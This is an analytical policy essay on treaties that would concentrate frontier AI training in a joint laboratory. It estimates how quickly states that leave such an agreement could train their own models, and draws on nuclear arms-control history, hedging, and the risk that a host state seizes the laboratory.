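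Each year, researchers also find ways to get the same performance from less training compute. Emery‑Xu and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that the compute needed for image recognition halves every six months. The figure is old and comes from a different branch of AI, so any calculation should also include slower rates.

### Catch-up time and warning margin

Breakout time is how long a leaver needs to reach a fixed goal. Catch-up time is how long it needs to match the joint laboratory, which may keep advancing. The two are equal only if the joint laboratory stops advancing. China, for example, can reproduce an American model about seven months later but remains about seven months behind.

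The warning margin is the time the other members have to spare:

warning margin = breakout time − (time to discovery + time to respond).

If it is negative, the state has its model before anyone can stop it or prepare for it.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues think a monopoly faces the same security problems as a system of inspected limits on AI, and they would ask five questions about any such system. How soon would others discover a violation? How long would breakout take? Could they disrupt the program between discovery and breakout? Where would the major powers stand if the system broke down? How do states get from the present situation to the proposed one? The answers to the first three determine the warning margin.

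Discovery depends heavily on what a state has to do. Construction is easy to see. Epoch AI dates the start of building work from satellite images, and low-resolution images are available about every three days, weather permitting. It also relies on permits and company announcements, which a government in breach of a treaty would presumably keep quiet. Even with these sources, its public database of data centres covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. Intelligence agencies can do better, but the gap suggests that the location of chips is not always widely known.

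A data centre's activity is much harder to see from above, because a building full of chips looks much the same whether it is running a model for customers or training a new one. Scher and colleagues would therefore begin by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. If the state expelled the inspectors, other states would know at once that something was wrong but could no longer see what happened next. They are in roughly this position with Iran, where inspectors are still shut out while officials raise the prospect of enriching uranium to 90%, according to Stephen N R in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*.

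Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a ban on a whole class of activity is easier to police than a rule that separates acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. This is an advantage of the monopoly design. Under a cap, inspectors must distinguish a permitted training run from one that is somewhat too large, even though both use the same chips and staff.

### Three states leave

Suppose three states decide to leave on the same day. State A has a national laboratory that the agreement caps at 10^26 FLOP per run. State B closed its laboratory but kept its chips to run the joint laboratory's models. State C gave up both its laboratory and its chips. Each wants to train a model with 10^27 FLOP, the amount the joint laboratory used for its best model so far.

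A and B each have the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, the size of the first Colossus after its expansion. C has to buy and house the same number, which would cost about $16 billion at Horinger's prices. With 200,000 chips, the run takes five months, and testing takes one month.

A needs a month to prepare a run ten times larger than it is used to. B needs two months to hire staff and seven to recover the methods, based on the American lead over China. It also needs four months to bring its chips together and connect them for training, about as long as xAI took to equip a factory. C needs 18 months to build its site, somewhat longer than experienced American firms need for a 200 MW site, and its chips arrive in that time. It needs a year for staff and methods. These preparation times are all guesses, and they matter less than the pattern across A, B and C.

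| Months needed | A: capped laboratory | B: chips only | C: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain chips | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Build or convert a site | 0 | 4 | 18 |
| Assemble staff and recover methods | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| Train | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Test | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Breakout time** | **7** | **15** | **24** |

The result for C assumes that someone will sell it chips. If the other members control the supply and refuse, C cannot break out. The result for A depends on how many chips it has. With a site like Colossus 2, A would train its model in under a month and break out in about three months, the same length as the NPT's notice period. Only the United States has such sites today, so a treaty that leaves enough time to respond to a breakout by any other country may not leave enough time to respond to one by the United States.

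If a departing state may hire, buy and build during its notice period but may not start the forbidden training run until the period ends, it must wait until both the notice period and its preparations are over. Training and testing the model then take another six months.

| Months from notice to a tested model | Ignoring the notice period | 3 months' notice | 4 months' notice | 12 months' notice |
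|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 9 | 10 | 18 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| C | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The shorter notice periods delay A by only two or three months and don't delay B or C, which are still preparing when the notice expires. Twelve months' notice delays A a great deal and B slightly. B can also rebuild its team while A waits, so under a 12-month rule, a government that kept a national laboratory as a hedge would have no head start over a neighbour that had kept only the chips.

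This holds only if A obeys the rule. By training in secret or in open breach, A could have its model in seven months, instead of 18 under 12 months' notice. It would save 11 months by breaking that rule but only two by breaking a three-month notice rule, so the rule that delays A most is also the one it gains most by breaking. C would gain nothing by cheating under either rule.

A treaty could also forbid preparation during the notice period, as the MIRI draft in effect does by removing the state's chips. If the treaty banned preparation but left the chips in place, the whole notice period would be added to each breakout time. With 12 months' notice, A would need 19 months, B 27 and C 36. But hiring researchers and ordering transformers are ordinary activities, so their purpose would be difficult to prove.

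C must begin building immediately, and satellites would show this within about a month. If the other members then need six months to respond, whether through sanctions, sabotage or expanding their own programs, the warning margin is 24 − 1 − 6 = 17 months.

B can start with the work that is hard to detect. Hiring and research take nine months, so B need not touch its chips until the fifth month. If inspectors notice in the sixth month, the margin is 15 − 6 − 6, or three months. Without inspectors, the others might not learn of the program until B announces the model, and the margin would be minus six months.

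A has very little to hide, because it needs no new building or staff and starts the forbidden run after a month of preparation. If inspectors catch the run a month after it starts, the margin is 7 − 2 − 6, or minus one month. Even with such prompt detection, the others would be too late unless they could respond in less than six months or A stopped when caught.

Formal notice improves all of these margins because it reduces the time to discovery to zero. If A gives three months' notice and waits for it to expire, the others have nine months and a margin of three. This favors a notice period short enough that states will observe it, since a longer one gives less warning if A ignores it.

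### If training becomes more efficient

The example assumes that training always takes 10^27 FLOP. If the compute needed for the same performance halves every six months, a state that starts training later needs less of it. State A starts after one month and saves half a month, for a breakout time of 6.5 months. State B starts after nine months and needs about a third of the compute, which reduces its breakout time to 11.8 months. State C needs an eighth of the compute and breaks out after 19.6 months. If the halving takes a year instead, the breakout times are 6.7, 13 and 20.8 months.

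Efficiency has a limited effect on breakout time because it shortens only the training. Even if training took no time, B would still need ten months for its team and tests, and C would need 19 months for its building.

The larger effect is on discovery. If the number of chips needed for the same five-month run halved every six months, after two years a state would need a sixteenth as many, or 12,500 H100s. At Horinger's proportions, these would draw about 26 MW and cost about $1 billion. C could build this site much faster than one for 200,000 chips and hide it far more easily among ordinary commercial data centres. Its breakout time would shorten and its time to discovery would lengthen, both to the disadvantage of the other members.

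All of this assumes that the departing state learns of the new methods. It probably would if laboratories were competing, since staff change jobs and companies publish models that others can study. A monopoly could keep more of its training techniques secret, which Emery‑Xu and colleagues mention as one way for it to stay ahead. A state that left such a monopoly might have to rediscover several years of progress on its own.

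### If AI does the research

Scher and colleagues warn that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, far more capable systems might follow within months or a few years. They cite independent experts whose median dates for this run from 2028 to 2033.

In the example, AI researchers would help B most. If they cut the time for staff and methods by two-thirds, B's nine months become three, and the four months it needs to reconnect its chips become the slowest step. B's breakout time then falls from 15 months to ten. A saves less than a month because it had little to recover, and C saves nothing because it is waiting for a building.

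Chips for running models would then be much more like Iran's 60% uranium, which is legal to hold and most of the way to what the treaty forbids. An agreement that closes national laboratories but leaves members with large numbers of such chips would rely on a shortage of human experts that no longer existed. B would still need a model able to do research. The joint laboratory could cut B off on the day B gave notice if B used its models only as a service, but B might not need to train anything if it had a copy of the weights.

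### If the joint laboratory keeps advancing

At the end of its breakout, each state has the model the joint laboratory had on the day that state decided to leave. A is therefore seven months behind, which is also China's position today, while B is 15 months behind and C is 24. To close the gap, a state that leaves has to grow faster than the joint laboratory.

Let T be the breakout time. Suppose that the joint laboratory's training runs double in size every d months and that the leaver's, once it has broken out, double every u months. By then the joint laboratory is T/d doublings ahead, and the leaver closes the gap by 1/u − 1/d doublings a month. This gives

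catch-up time = T × d / (d − u).

If u is at least as large as d, the leaver never catches up. The computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the joint laboratory kept up that pace and the leaver doubled its own computing power every five months, catch-up time would be three and a half times breakout time, or about two years for A, over four for B and seven for C.

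A may be unable to catch up even in two years. If it doubled its computing power every five months, it would end with the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s, which would cost about $180 billion at Horinger's prices. C would need about 800 million, so for practical purposes it would never catch up. Efficiency gains do not change this if both sides share them, and they put the leaver further behind if the joint laboratory keeps them secret.

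Automated research would widen the gap further if the joint laboratory had it first. If the effective size of the laboratory's runs doubled every three and a half months instead of every seven, A would be two doublings behind at the end of its breakout instead of one. Although automated research shortened B's breakout time, it could also leave B permanently unable to reach the frontier.

If the whole agreement collapses and the joint laboratory stops work, catch-up time equals breakout time, and the order in which the former members finish is what matters. A would have its model eight months before B and 17 months before C. Emery‑Xu and colleagues want a design that leaves no major power worse off after a collapse than it was before the agreement. If the United States had become a B while China remained an A, a seven-month American lead would have turned into an eight-month Chinese one. Neither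 government could accept an agreement that allowed this, so both would have to keep their laboratories or both close them.

If both keep capped laboratories, each has less to fear from a collapse, but both can break out in about seven months. Emery‑Xu and colleagues worry that such caps hold many competitors close to the frontier and so raise the chance that one of them cheats. If both close their laboratories, breakout takes longer for everyone, but one has to close first, and it is a B facing an A until the other follows.

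## The national capacity a state gives up or keeps

A government that closes its frontier laboratory before its rival does will want to keep some capacity in reserve in case the rival never follows. Scholars of nuclear weapons call this hedging. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), the political scientist Ariel Levite defined a nuclear hedge as an option to acquire nuclear weapons within several weeks to a few years, using domestic technology. The capacity behind that option is called latency.

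### Hedges, arsenals and violations

In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2009) recalls asking in 1976 whether India, which had exploded a nuclear device two years earlier, had the bomb. He decided that people cared that India had the experts, laboratories and equipment to make a weapon, and hardly cared whether it had a finished one in storage. He compared this to Switzerland, which did not really have an army but could have one a day after deciding to. Schelling thought the useful answer to his question was a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce, and how soon.

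A state with no arsenal to use today can still have a hedge, which is the capacity to produce one later. Japan is the usual example. The Nation's *Reaching Zero* says Japan could have a bomb "in short order" and cites a State Department count of some fifty other countries that could also build one. Having a hedge does not violate the NPT, which lets members enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection.

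Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) distinguishes hedging from hiding, which means building the weapon in secret. Hiding is cheating only if the state has promised not to build the weapon. Libya cheated because it joined the NPT in 1975 and later bought bomb technology in secret. South Africa hid its bombs but did not cheat, because it dismantled them before joining the treaty.

Keeping the capacity to build a nuclear bomb can be dangerous even when it is lawful. Matthew Fuhrmann argues in *Influence Without Arms* (2024) that this capacity, known as nuclear latency, can deter an enemy, who has to expect a bomb later, but can also provoke an attack meant to prevent one. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's enrichment plants in 2025, although neither the IAEA nor American intelligence had found that Iran was building a bomb.

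Under a monopoly on frontier AI, a state would be hedging if it kept chips and a team that trained small, permitted models, and cheating if it secretly trained a large one. If national laboratories are uncapped, this distinction almost disappears, because the state's hedge is a working frontier laboratory whose latest model already provides the capability that hedging would otherwise only keep within reach.

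### The parts of an AI hedge

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country needs to build a nuclear bomb, besides the will to do so. His list, which he calls incomplete, includes fissile material, physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, processing plants, money, a test site, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. The equivalent list for AI has six main items. The last column of the table is a rough judgment.

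| Item | Monopoly | Capped national laboratories | Uncapped national laboratories | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Those for running models stay | Stay, with a limit on each training run | Stay | They run for years but fall behind within one or two |
| Sites and power | Stay, for other uses | Stay | Stay | Decades, with new cooling and wiring |
| Staff | Join the joint laboratory or do other work | Stay in practice, on smaller runs | Stay in practice | A few years without practice |
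| Unpublished methods | The joint laboratory has the new ones | Partly stay | Stay | Months to a couple of years |
| Model weights | The joint laboratory has them | Members keep their own | Members keep their own and may license shared ones | Files last indefinitely, but better models overtake them |
| Chipmaking | Stays, but may have to supply the joint laboratory first | Stays | Stays | Years, if foreign suppliers keep servicing the machines |

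Chips lose value mainly because other people get more of them. If the joint laboratory doubled its computing power every seven months, a state that started with as much compute as the laboratory and bought no more would have about 30% as much as the laboratory after one year and 9% after two. Sites keep their value much longer, because a grid connection for several hundred megawatts is slow to obtain and a state that converts its data centre to ordinary commercial use keeps the connection.

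An agreement might give members copies of the joint laboratory's weights as reassurance. A member with enough chips could use the model at once, so the copies would be closer to an arsenal than to a hedge.

Chipmaking is the rarest of these capacities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59. The Netherlands makes essential machines and Taiwan runs the most advanced factories, but neither could produce a frontier chip alone.

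These countries have more leverage over their partners than fallback capacity. Belfield suggests that America's allies could threaten to start a joint project without it, using Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He doubts the threat is very credible, because the East Asian members depend on the United States for defence against China.

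### The chips a monopoly leaves behind

A monopoly cannot remove every chip that could train a model, because hospitals, offices and schools need chips to use AI. Emery‑Xu and colleagues warn that restricting chips will be difficult or impossible if the chips national economies depend on are good enough for advanced AI. To a large extent they are, since the same chips can usually train models as well as run them.

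How much this matters depends on the size of frontier training runs. Belfield thinks a run of 10^29 FLOP could be possible by 2030, using the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia H100s. A country with 200,000 H100s in ordinary use would need five months for a run of 10^27 FLOP, but more than 40 years for one of 10^29. Its chips would be a good hedge against losing access to today's models, but they would be almost useless for matching the joint laboratory in 2030 unless better algorithms greatly reduced the compute required.

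Using these chips for training would also disrupt the economy. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), describes a similar problem with Israel's army. Most of the army is a reserve, drawn from so much of the workforce that the country cannot stay mobilized for long. Once it calls up the reserve, it is under pressure to strike or stand down. A government that took chips from banks and hospitals would likewise be under pressure to finish the forbidden training run quickly.

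The interruption would at least alert other members. A government could avoid the interruption by diverting a tenth of its chips at a time, but the run would then take ten times as long. An agreement could make diversion harder still by spreading the chips among many small sites, limiting the connections between them, or supplying chips designed only to run models. Each measure would make the chips somewhat less useful for lawful work.

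### How skill fades

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) examines how the ability to design nuclear weapons developed and spread, using historical records and designers' recollections. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes its definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store it in a document and copy it. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words or symbols, and perhaps cannot be. Apprentices learn it by working with someone who has it.

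The two sociologists summarized their findings in The Independent. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program, expected most of the difficulty to be in producing plutonium and enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering work the physicists had underestimated.

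MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in an important but qualified sense. A country that wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the technology. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) extends the idea to whole weapons complexes. On this view, disarmament is hardest to reverse when a state also dissolves its weapons institutions and lets their skills disappear.

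A state can lose the ability to make a weapons material even if it never disarms. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a classified warhead material, around 1989. When the government needed more for old warheads, it had few records of the process and most of the staff had left, the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009. Engineers built a new plant but at first could not make the material work. They eventually found that the original process had relied on an impurity that their improved process removed. The records did not mention the impurity's role because nobody had known about it.

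Training a frontier model probably involves similar knowledge. The staff have to keep a huge number of chips working together for months, choose the data, and recognise a failing run before it wastes millions of dollars. A team that only adapts the joint laboratory's models gets little practice in any of this. Staff at a capped laboratory keep much more of this knowledge, though problems that appear only on the largest runs would still be new to them. AI methods also change faster than bomb designs, so a researcher who returns after two years away has to learn new methods as well as regain lost skills.

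MacKenzie and Spinardi's finding holds less strongly when AI writes code and does research. A person's reasons for adjusting a training run often stay in that person's head, but when an AI agent does the same work, its commands, results and corrections go into a log, which a laboratory can copy or use to train the next agent. This makes some of the tacit knowledge explicit, and the rest may be in the agent's weights, which can also be copied.

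Under a monopoly, however, the joint laboratory would have both the logs and the agents. A state that left with copies of them could rebuild a team quickly. A state that had only rented the agents as a service might be worse off than if the agents had never existed, because its engineers would have lost practice by handing their work to them. The agents would also help less with physical work, such as commissioning a new type of chip or repairing a cooling system.

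### Schelling on the ability to rearm

Schelling argued in "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament," published in Foreign Affairs in 1962, that abolishing weapons would not abolish deterrence, because states would still know how to make them. A government thinking of breaking the agreement would have to expect the others to rearm too, and that threat would deter it as weapons had before. The agreement would be stable if nobody could gain much by rearming first.

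A small calculation shows why the hedges have to be roughly equal. Suppose one state breaks the agreement and needs T₁ months to rearm. Another discovers this after D months, starts at once, and needs T₂ months. The first state then has the weapon to itself for

D + T₂ − T₁ months.

If two states need the same time to break out, the one that starts first has the capability alone only for as long as the other takes to discover the breakout. If the first state needs 7 months, the second needs 15, and discovery takes 2, the first has the capability alone for 10 months. The slower state would gain nothing by starting first, because even if its rival took 6 months to notice, the rival would finish 2 months earlier. The faster state would be tempted to break the agreement, and the slower one would know it, even though both had complied.

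Schelling reaches the same conclusion in his 1966 book. According to the passages in Isegoria, a difference in how quickly two sides could rearm with nuclear weapons could be decisive, because the side that expected to get the first few dozen megatons would expect to dominate the other. He added that a state could stop its rival without nuclear weapons. The rival's nuclear plants, which he likened to the king in chess, could be destroyed by commandos, saboteurs or ordinary explosives.

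The writer Jonathan Schell drew more hope from the same idea. Peace Calendar's review of his book *The Abolition* describes the ability to rearm as the centrepiece of his disarmament proposal. That ability assures governments and military planners of a way out if disarmament breaks down, so they can risk starting.

By 2009 Schelling was much gloomier. He expected a dozen or so former nuclear powers to have plans for rapid rearmament, with drills and lists of one another's facilities to target. The first to rearm might bomb its rivals' plants or demand that they admit inspectors and saboteurs. He called this "a nervous world." His most hopeful suggestion was a crash agreement under which all sides would build small arsenals together, using the inspections already in place.

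In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) rejects most of the premises behind this prediction. Schelling assumed that many governments could hide bomb material, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. Bollfrass thinks only the United States and Russia could plausibly hide what they would need. In the case of AI, weights are easier to hide than plutonium, but the chips for a large training run fill a building.

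Bollfrass also denies that a few bombs would let one country dictate to the rest. He borrows an argument from the writer Ward Wilson that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, for instance, the Union burned Atlanta and took Richmond, but the war ended only when the Confederate armies were surrounded. That claim seems too strong for nuclear weapons, since Japan surrendered within days of losing two cities, although historians dispute how much the bombs contributed. The objection is stronger for AI at present, because American models have led Chinese ones by about seven months without letting the United States dictate anything to China. That could change if a leading model greatly accelerated work on its successor.

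Bollfrass expects a disarmed world to have a better enforcement system than today's Security Council, one that can respond quickly to a violation with conventional force. But his reason is that the major powers would not have disarmed without it, so anyone who doubts that they can create such a system will conclude that they will not disarm.

Bollfrass accepts that every responsible government would have a plan to rearm, but he denies that it would rush to use the plan. He argues that it would weigh the drawbacks first, and that Russia and the United States would have improved their relations before disarming. The first argument is fair, and Schelling does make panic sound almost automatic. The second looks weaker now. Bollfrass was writing in December 2009, a few months before the two countries signed New START, and by 2023 Russia had suspended the treaty. Members of a joint AI laboratory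 could also fall out, so their hedges should be close enough to equal that the agreement does not depend on goodwill.

Equality alone would not make the hedges safe. In Schelling's account of 1914, European armies' preparations for defence looked the same as preparations for attack, and it was dangerous to stop the trains once they were moving. A state that suspected a rival of starting a forbidden training run might gather its own chips as a precaution, and the rival would see the very preparations it feared. Inspectors who could quickly show that the first suspicion was mistaken might prevent more trouble than a larger hedge would.

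### Ukraine, Libya and South Africa

Governments that fear giving up a hedge often cite Ukraine. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads and a few thousand shorter-range ones. It had a missile factory but no warhead plant, and Moscow controlled the launch codes. It sent the weapons to Russia and received reactor fuel, money and the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022.

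Ukraine thus gave up weapons it could not recover in exchange for a promise that Russia could break, and none of the signatories had promised to defend it. But keeping the weapons may not have been a real alternative. Ukraine would have had to take control of them and learn to maintain them while its economy was collapsing and both Russia and the United States opposed its keeping them. Kazakhstan returned more than a thousand warheads in exchange for similar assurances, and no country has invaded it.

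Libya gave up much less. In December 2003, Muammar Gaddafi's government agreed to surrender its secret nuclear weapons program, which consisted mainly of centrifuge parts, many still in crates, and a bomb design bought from a Pakistani smuggling network. The United States flew the most sensitive material to Tennessee. Sanctions ended and diplomatic relations resumed. In 2011, NATO bombed Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. The same year, North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament deal had been a trick to prepare for an attack.

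That argument, which other governments have heard many times since, exaggerates what Libya had. Its centrifuges were unassembled and it had few engineers who could run them, so it was years from a bomb and might not have had one by 2011. Gaddafi had no working deterrent to give up, though he may have lost some bargaining power.

South Africa is the only one of the three that gave up finished weapons of its own. It had built six bombs and started a seventh. Emery‑Xu and colleagues cite it as a state that developed nuclear weapons entirely undetected, although a Soviet satellite had spotted its desert test site in 1977. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the bombs dismantled, South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, and he revealed the program in 1993. The country was not attacked afterward. The government destroyed its design documents but kept the highly enriched uranium, the hardest part of the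 hedge to replace, under inspection.

The danger to South Africa had largely passed before it disarmed, since Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk's government may also have preferred not to leave bombs to its successor. A state with a hostile neighbour would need to know what that neighbour was giving up, and perhaps have an ally committed to defending it, before it could safely surrender anything comparable.

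### The case for independent national AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that a great power should not give up its own frontier AI, because independent, cutting-edge AI will be essential for fighting wars and competing economically. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts and regulators would hold the United States to it. They also argue that slowing everyone down would help whoever was behind, and they place China behind in both models and chips.

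Their argument about verification is the most relevant to a joint laboratory. The same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find no change in it. They conclude that nobody can limit military AI separately from civilian AI. A footnote discloses that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote this part of the article and that they edited it. They recommend that the United States deny China chips and chipmaking tools and advance as fast as possible.

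I think Dodge and Hochberg's article is right that military and civilian models are hard to separate, but this is a weaker objection to a monopoly, which would forbid all large training runs whatever their purpose. The article is inconsistent about chips. It denies that computing power can be inspected or capped, then proposes strict controls on who gets the hardware, including chips already sold. Stopping a sale is easier than monitoring a data centre, but both require knowing where the chips are. Dodge and Hochberg report smuggling through Singapore and Chinese use of restricted chips through cloud services. They also cite estimates that the American advantage in this hardware has a half-life of five to ten years, so the controls they propose may work only temporarily.

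Emery‑Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The powers that banned biological weapons had nuclear ones, and British analysts thought germ weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a megaton bomb. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit but not developing them. In these cases, the major powers gave up activities they barely valued or could quickly resume, whereas a monopoly would require them to give up much more.

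The main objection to universal independence is that if every state keeps its own AI program as a hedge, the result is a race. A stock of uranium large enough for one bomb stays large enough, so a state can build its nuclear hedge and stop. An AI hedge against falling behind has to grow whenever a rival's laboratory grows. The rival sees that growth and expands its own laboratory in response, even though each government can honestly call its program insurance.

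Whether this objection succeeds depends on whether more AI eventually stops adding much security. Emery‑Xu and colleagues note that once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack, another warhead added little, which made it easier to agree on limits. They think it is unknown whether AI will reach a similar plateau. If it does, national laboratories could stop near it, and coexistence would become much safer. If it does not, uncapped hedges will keep growing until money or electricity runs out. Dodge and Hochberg would prefer that race to an agreement because they expect the United States to win it. Germany or Canada might accept every premise about the value of independent AI but be unable to afford it.

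### Giving up capacity in stages

A state can keep its laboratory open when it first joins. Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would take over frontier training in five phases. He would begin with an experiment and bring in the other laboratories only if it worked. The last column of the table shows what an ally would still have at home under this plan.

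| Phase | What happens | What an ally still has at home |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreement | Members choose partners and sites and order the next generation of chips in advance | Everything it had |
| 2. Pilot | The partnership builds a cluster and trains one frontier model | Everything it had, plus access to that model |
| 3. Growth | Members decide every one to two years whether to fund a larger cluster | Whatever it can afford besides its contribution |
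| 4. Folding in | Most or all of the largest training runs move to the partnership | Older chips, smaller laboratories and any chipmaking industry |
| 5. Agreements with adversaries | The partnership offers monitoring and information to states such as China | The same as in phase 4 |

Belfield would not ban private frontier training in the fourth phase. Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. When the next generation of chips arrived, the partnership would pass its old ones to licensed companies or public agencies in member countries. Those companies and agencies might also receive the model weights, under monitoring, much as power stations receive low-enriched uranium from a central plant. Private developers could join the partnership, build on its models or train smaller ones of their own.

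A member would lose little by leaving in the early phases. If it withdrew after a disappointing pilot, it would lose its contribution but still have its laboratory. Belfield expects members to be free to withdraw throughout. He would give most of them consultation instead of a vote, since the United States would make the main decisions. Much of their influence would therefore come from being able to leave, and that influence would be greatest while their own laboratories were still running.

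That influence shrinks in the fourth phase without a new treaty. Once the partnership has the only new chips, a member's laboratory falls a generation behind, which is one to two years at Belfield's pace. The gap stays at about one generation if the member keeps receiving the old chips, and grows if it leaves and receives none. A government could lose the practical option of independence through a purchasing decision that its parliament never debated. It would be safer to require each member's explicit consent before chipmakers stopped selling to its national laboratory.

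Members would also give up unequal amounts of capacity. Belfield would put the clusters in the United States, so once its allies had merged their projects into the partnership, the United States would still have sites, power and probably most of the experienced staff. Schelling's argument suggests exchanging capacity in steps that leave each member needing roughly the same time to rebuild. For example, the partnership could keep a working cluster in Europe and another in East Asia, with enough local staff to run them. Belfield considers a distributed project but thinks it would be slower, more expensive and less secure.

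Belfield considers the risk of espionage too high for China to join in any phase. The allies would therefore give up their separate laboratories to the partnership while China, their main rival, kept its own. This makes the plan easier for Washington to accept, since the partnership would be a hedge against China. But the race with China would continue after the allied projects merged, and a member that left in the fourth phase would have to find chips while both sides were still competing for them.

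## Seizure of the joint laboratory by its host state

Belfield's plan would put the partnership's clusters in the United States, where the US government could seize them. Any monopoly has a version of this problem, because most members give up their frontier capacity while the world's best laboratory sits in one country's territory. A treaty can forbid the host to withdraw, as the ITER agreement does, but the host's police would still control access to the site.

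### Why a host could break out at once

A host that takes over the joint laboratory already has the chips, the site, the staff and a trained model. Every term in the formula for breakout time is therefore zero or close to it, and a host that wants only the newest existing model could be using it within days. Detecting the takeover quickly would hardly help the other members. If they learned of it within an hour but needed six months to respond, their warning margin would be minus six months.

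Training the next model would take longer. Many of the staff would be foreigners, who might go home or refuse to work. If the host held half the laboratory's chips, a run that took the whole laboratory three months would take the host six.

The host state might seize the laboratory without using soldiers. MacAskill's project would hire one or more companies to develop its models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of which are American-owned. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government might centralise AI development under its own control. The Defense Production Act lets a president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. Legal opinion is divided on whether this power extends to taking over frontier AI, especially without the approval of Congress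 or the courts. For the other members, an order served on the contractor could have the same effect as a military seizure, but it would look much less like an act of war.

Copying weights is also very different from seizing a uranium plant. A state that seizes a plant cannot move it and has to operate it for months at a known site. If the state removes uranium, an honest count will show that some is missing. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so a count would not reveal the copy. The host could run the copy in another data centre, where an attack on the laboratory would not affect it. It could also make the copy long before any open break, while it was still voting and paying its dues.

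The host could run its copy of the weights on the chips that a monopoly leaves for everyday use, but the joint laboratory would overtake it if the laboratory kept working. To stay ahead, the host would therefore need to take the data centres as well as the weights. Taking the data centres is a public act, and the nuclear planners of 1946 designed their scheme around public seizures of this kind.

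### The strategic balance of 1946

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the United Nations set up a commission to control atomic energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published that March, recommended that the United States propose an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own and run all the dangerous activities, including the plants that made bomb material, and leave safer work in national and private hands.

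The consultants accepted that the Authority could not defend its plants against the country hosting them, and that a United Nations guard would be "little more than a token". They wanted the charter itself to fix the locations of the plants and stockpiles to keep a "strategic balance" among nations. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have similar plants on theirs. The dangerous plants would therefore be distributed among countries on security grounds. Each country could then choose the site within its borders and use the electricity the plant produced.

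Spreading the plants would have achieved little if each one held material ready for a bomb. The consultants therefore wanted small stockpiles, diluted where possible or "denatured", meaning treated to make them unsuitable for bombs. A state that seized a plant would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war, so it would gain no immediate advantage, and the seizure would give everyone else a "dramatic danger signal".

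*The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, quotes one member of the group describing an imaginary seizure. The ruler of Ruritania sends soldiers to expel the Authority's staff and take over a plant. He needs about a year to make a bomb. When the other countries get no satisfactory answer about their inspectors, they go to war with conventional weapons, and their aircraft target the plant first. The scheme gave other countries time to act, but they still had to be willing to fight.

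The balance would also have taken years to build. In the meantime the plants would remain in the United States, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured readers that the country would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down. It also acknowledged that until the Authority had plants elsewhere, other nations could rely only on America's peaceful intentions or on secret programs of their own. The other members of an AI monopoly that began with most of its data centres in the United States would have the same choice.

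### A year's warning and Baruch's demand for punishment

The War Department's *The Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security* (1947) also estimated that a violator would need about a year to make bombs in quantity with seized plants, and that the United States could expect at most about a year's warning after a major violation. The department concluded that the country should indefinitely keep its knowledge and industrial capacity to make bombs as a hedge, even if international control succeeded.

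The department also worried about radioactive by-products from power plants, which a state might use as a weapon with little or no warning. A finished AI model in a seized data centre is more like those by-products than like diluted uranium, because the state could use it immediately.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations. Baruch thought the scheme would give only three months to a year of warning, and that new techniques might shorten that further. In June 1946 he demanded swift and certain punishment for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed adding penalties, apparently because they thought penalties were politically unworkable. Lilienthal agreed that the original plan was only a warning device but argued that absolute security was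 unattainable.

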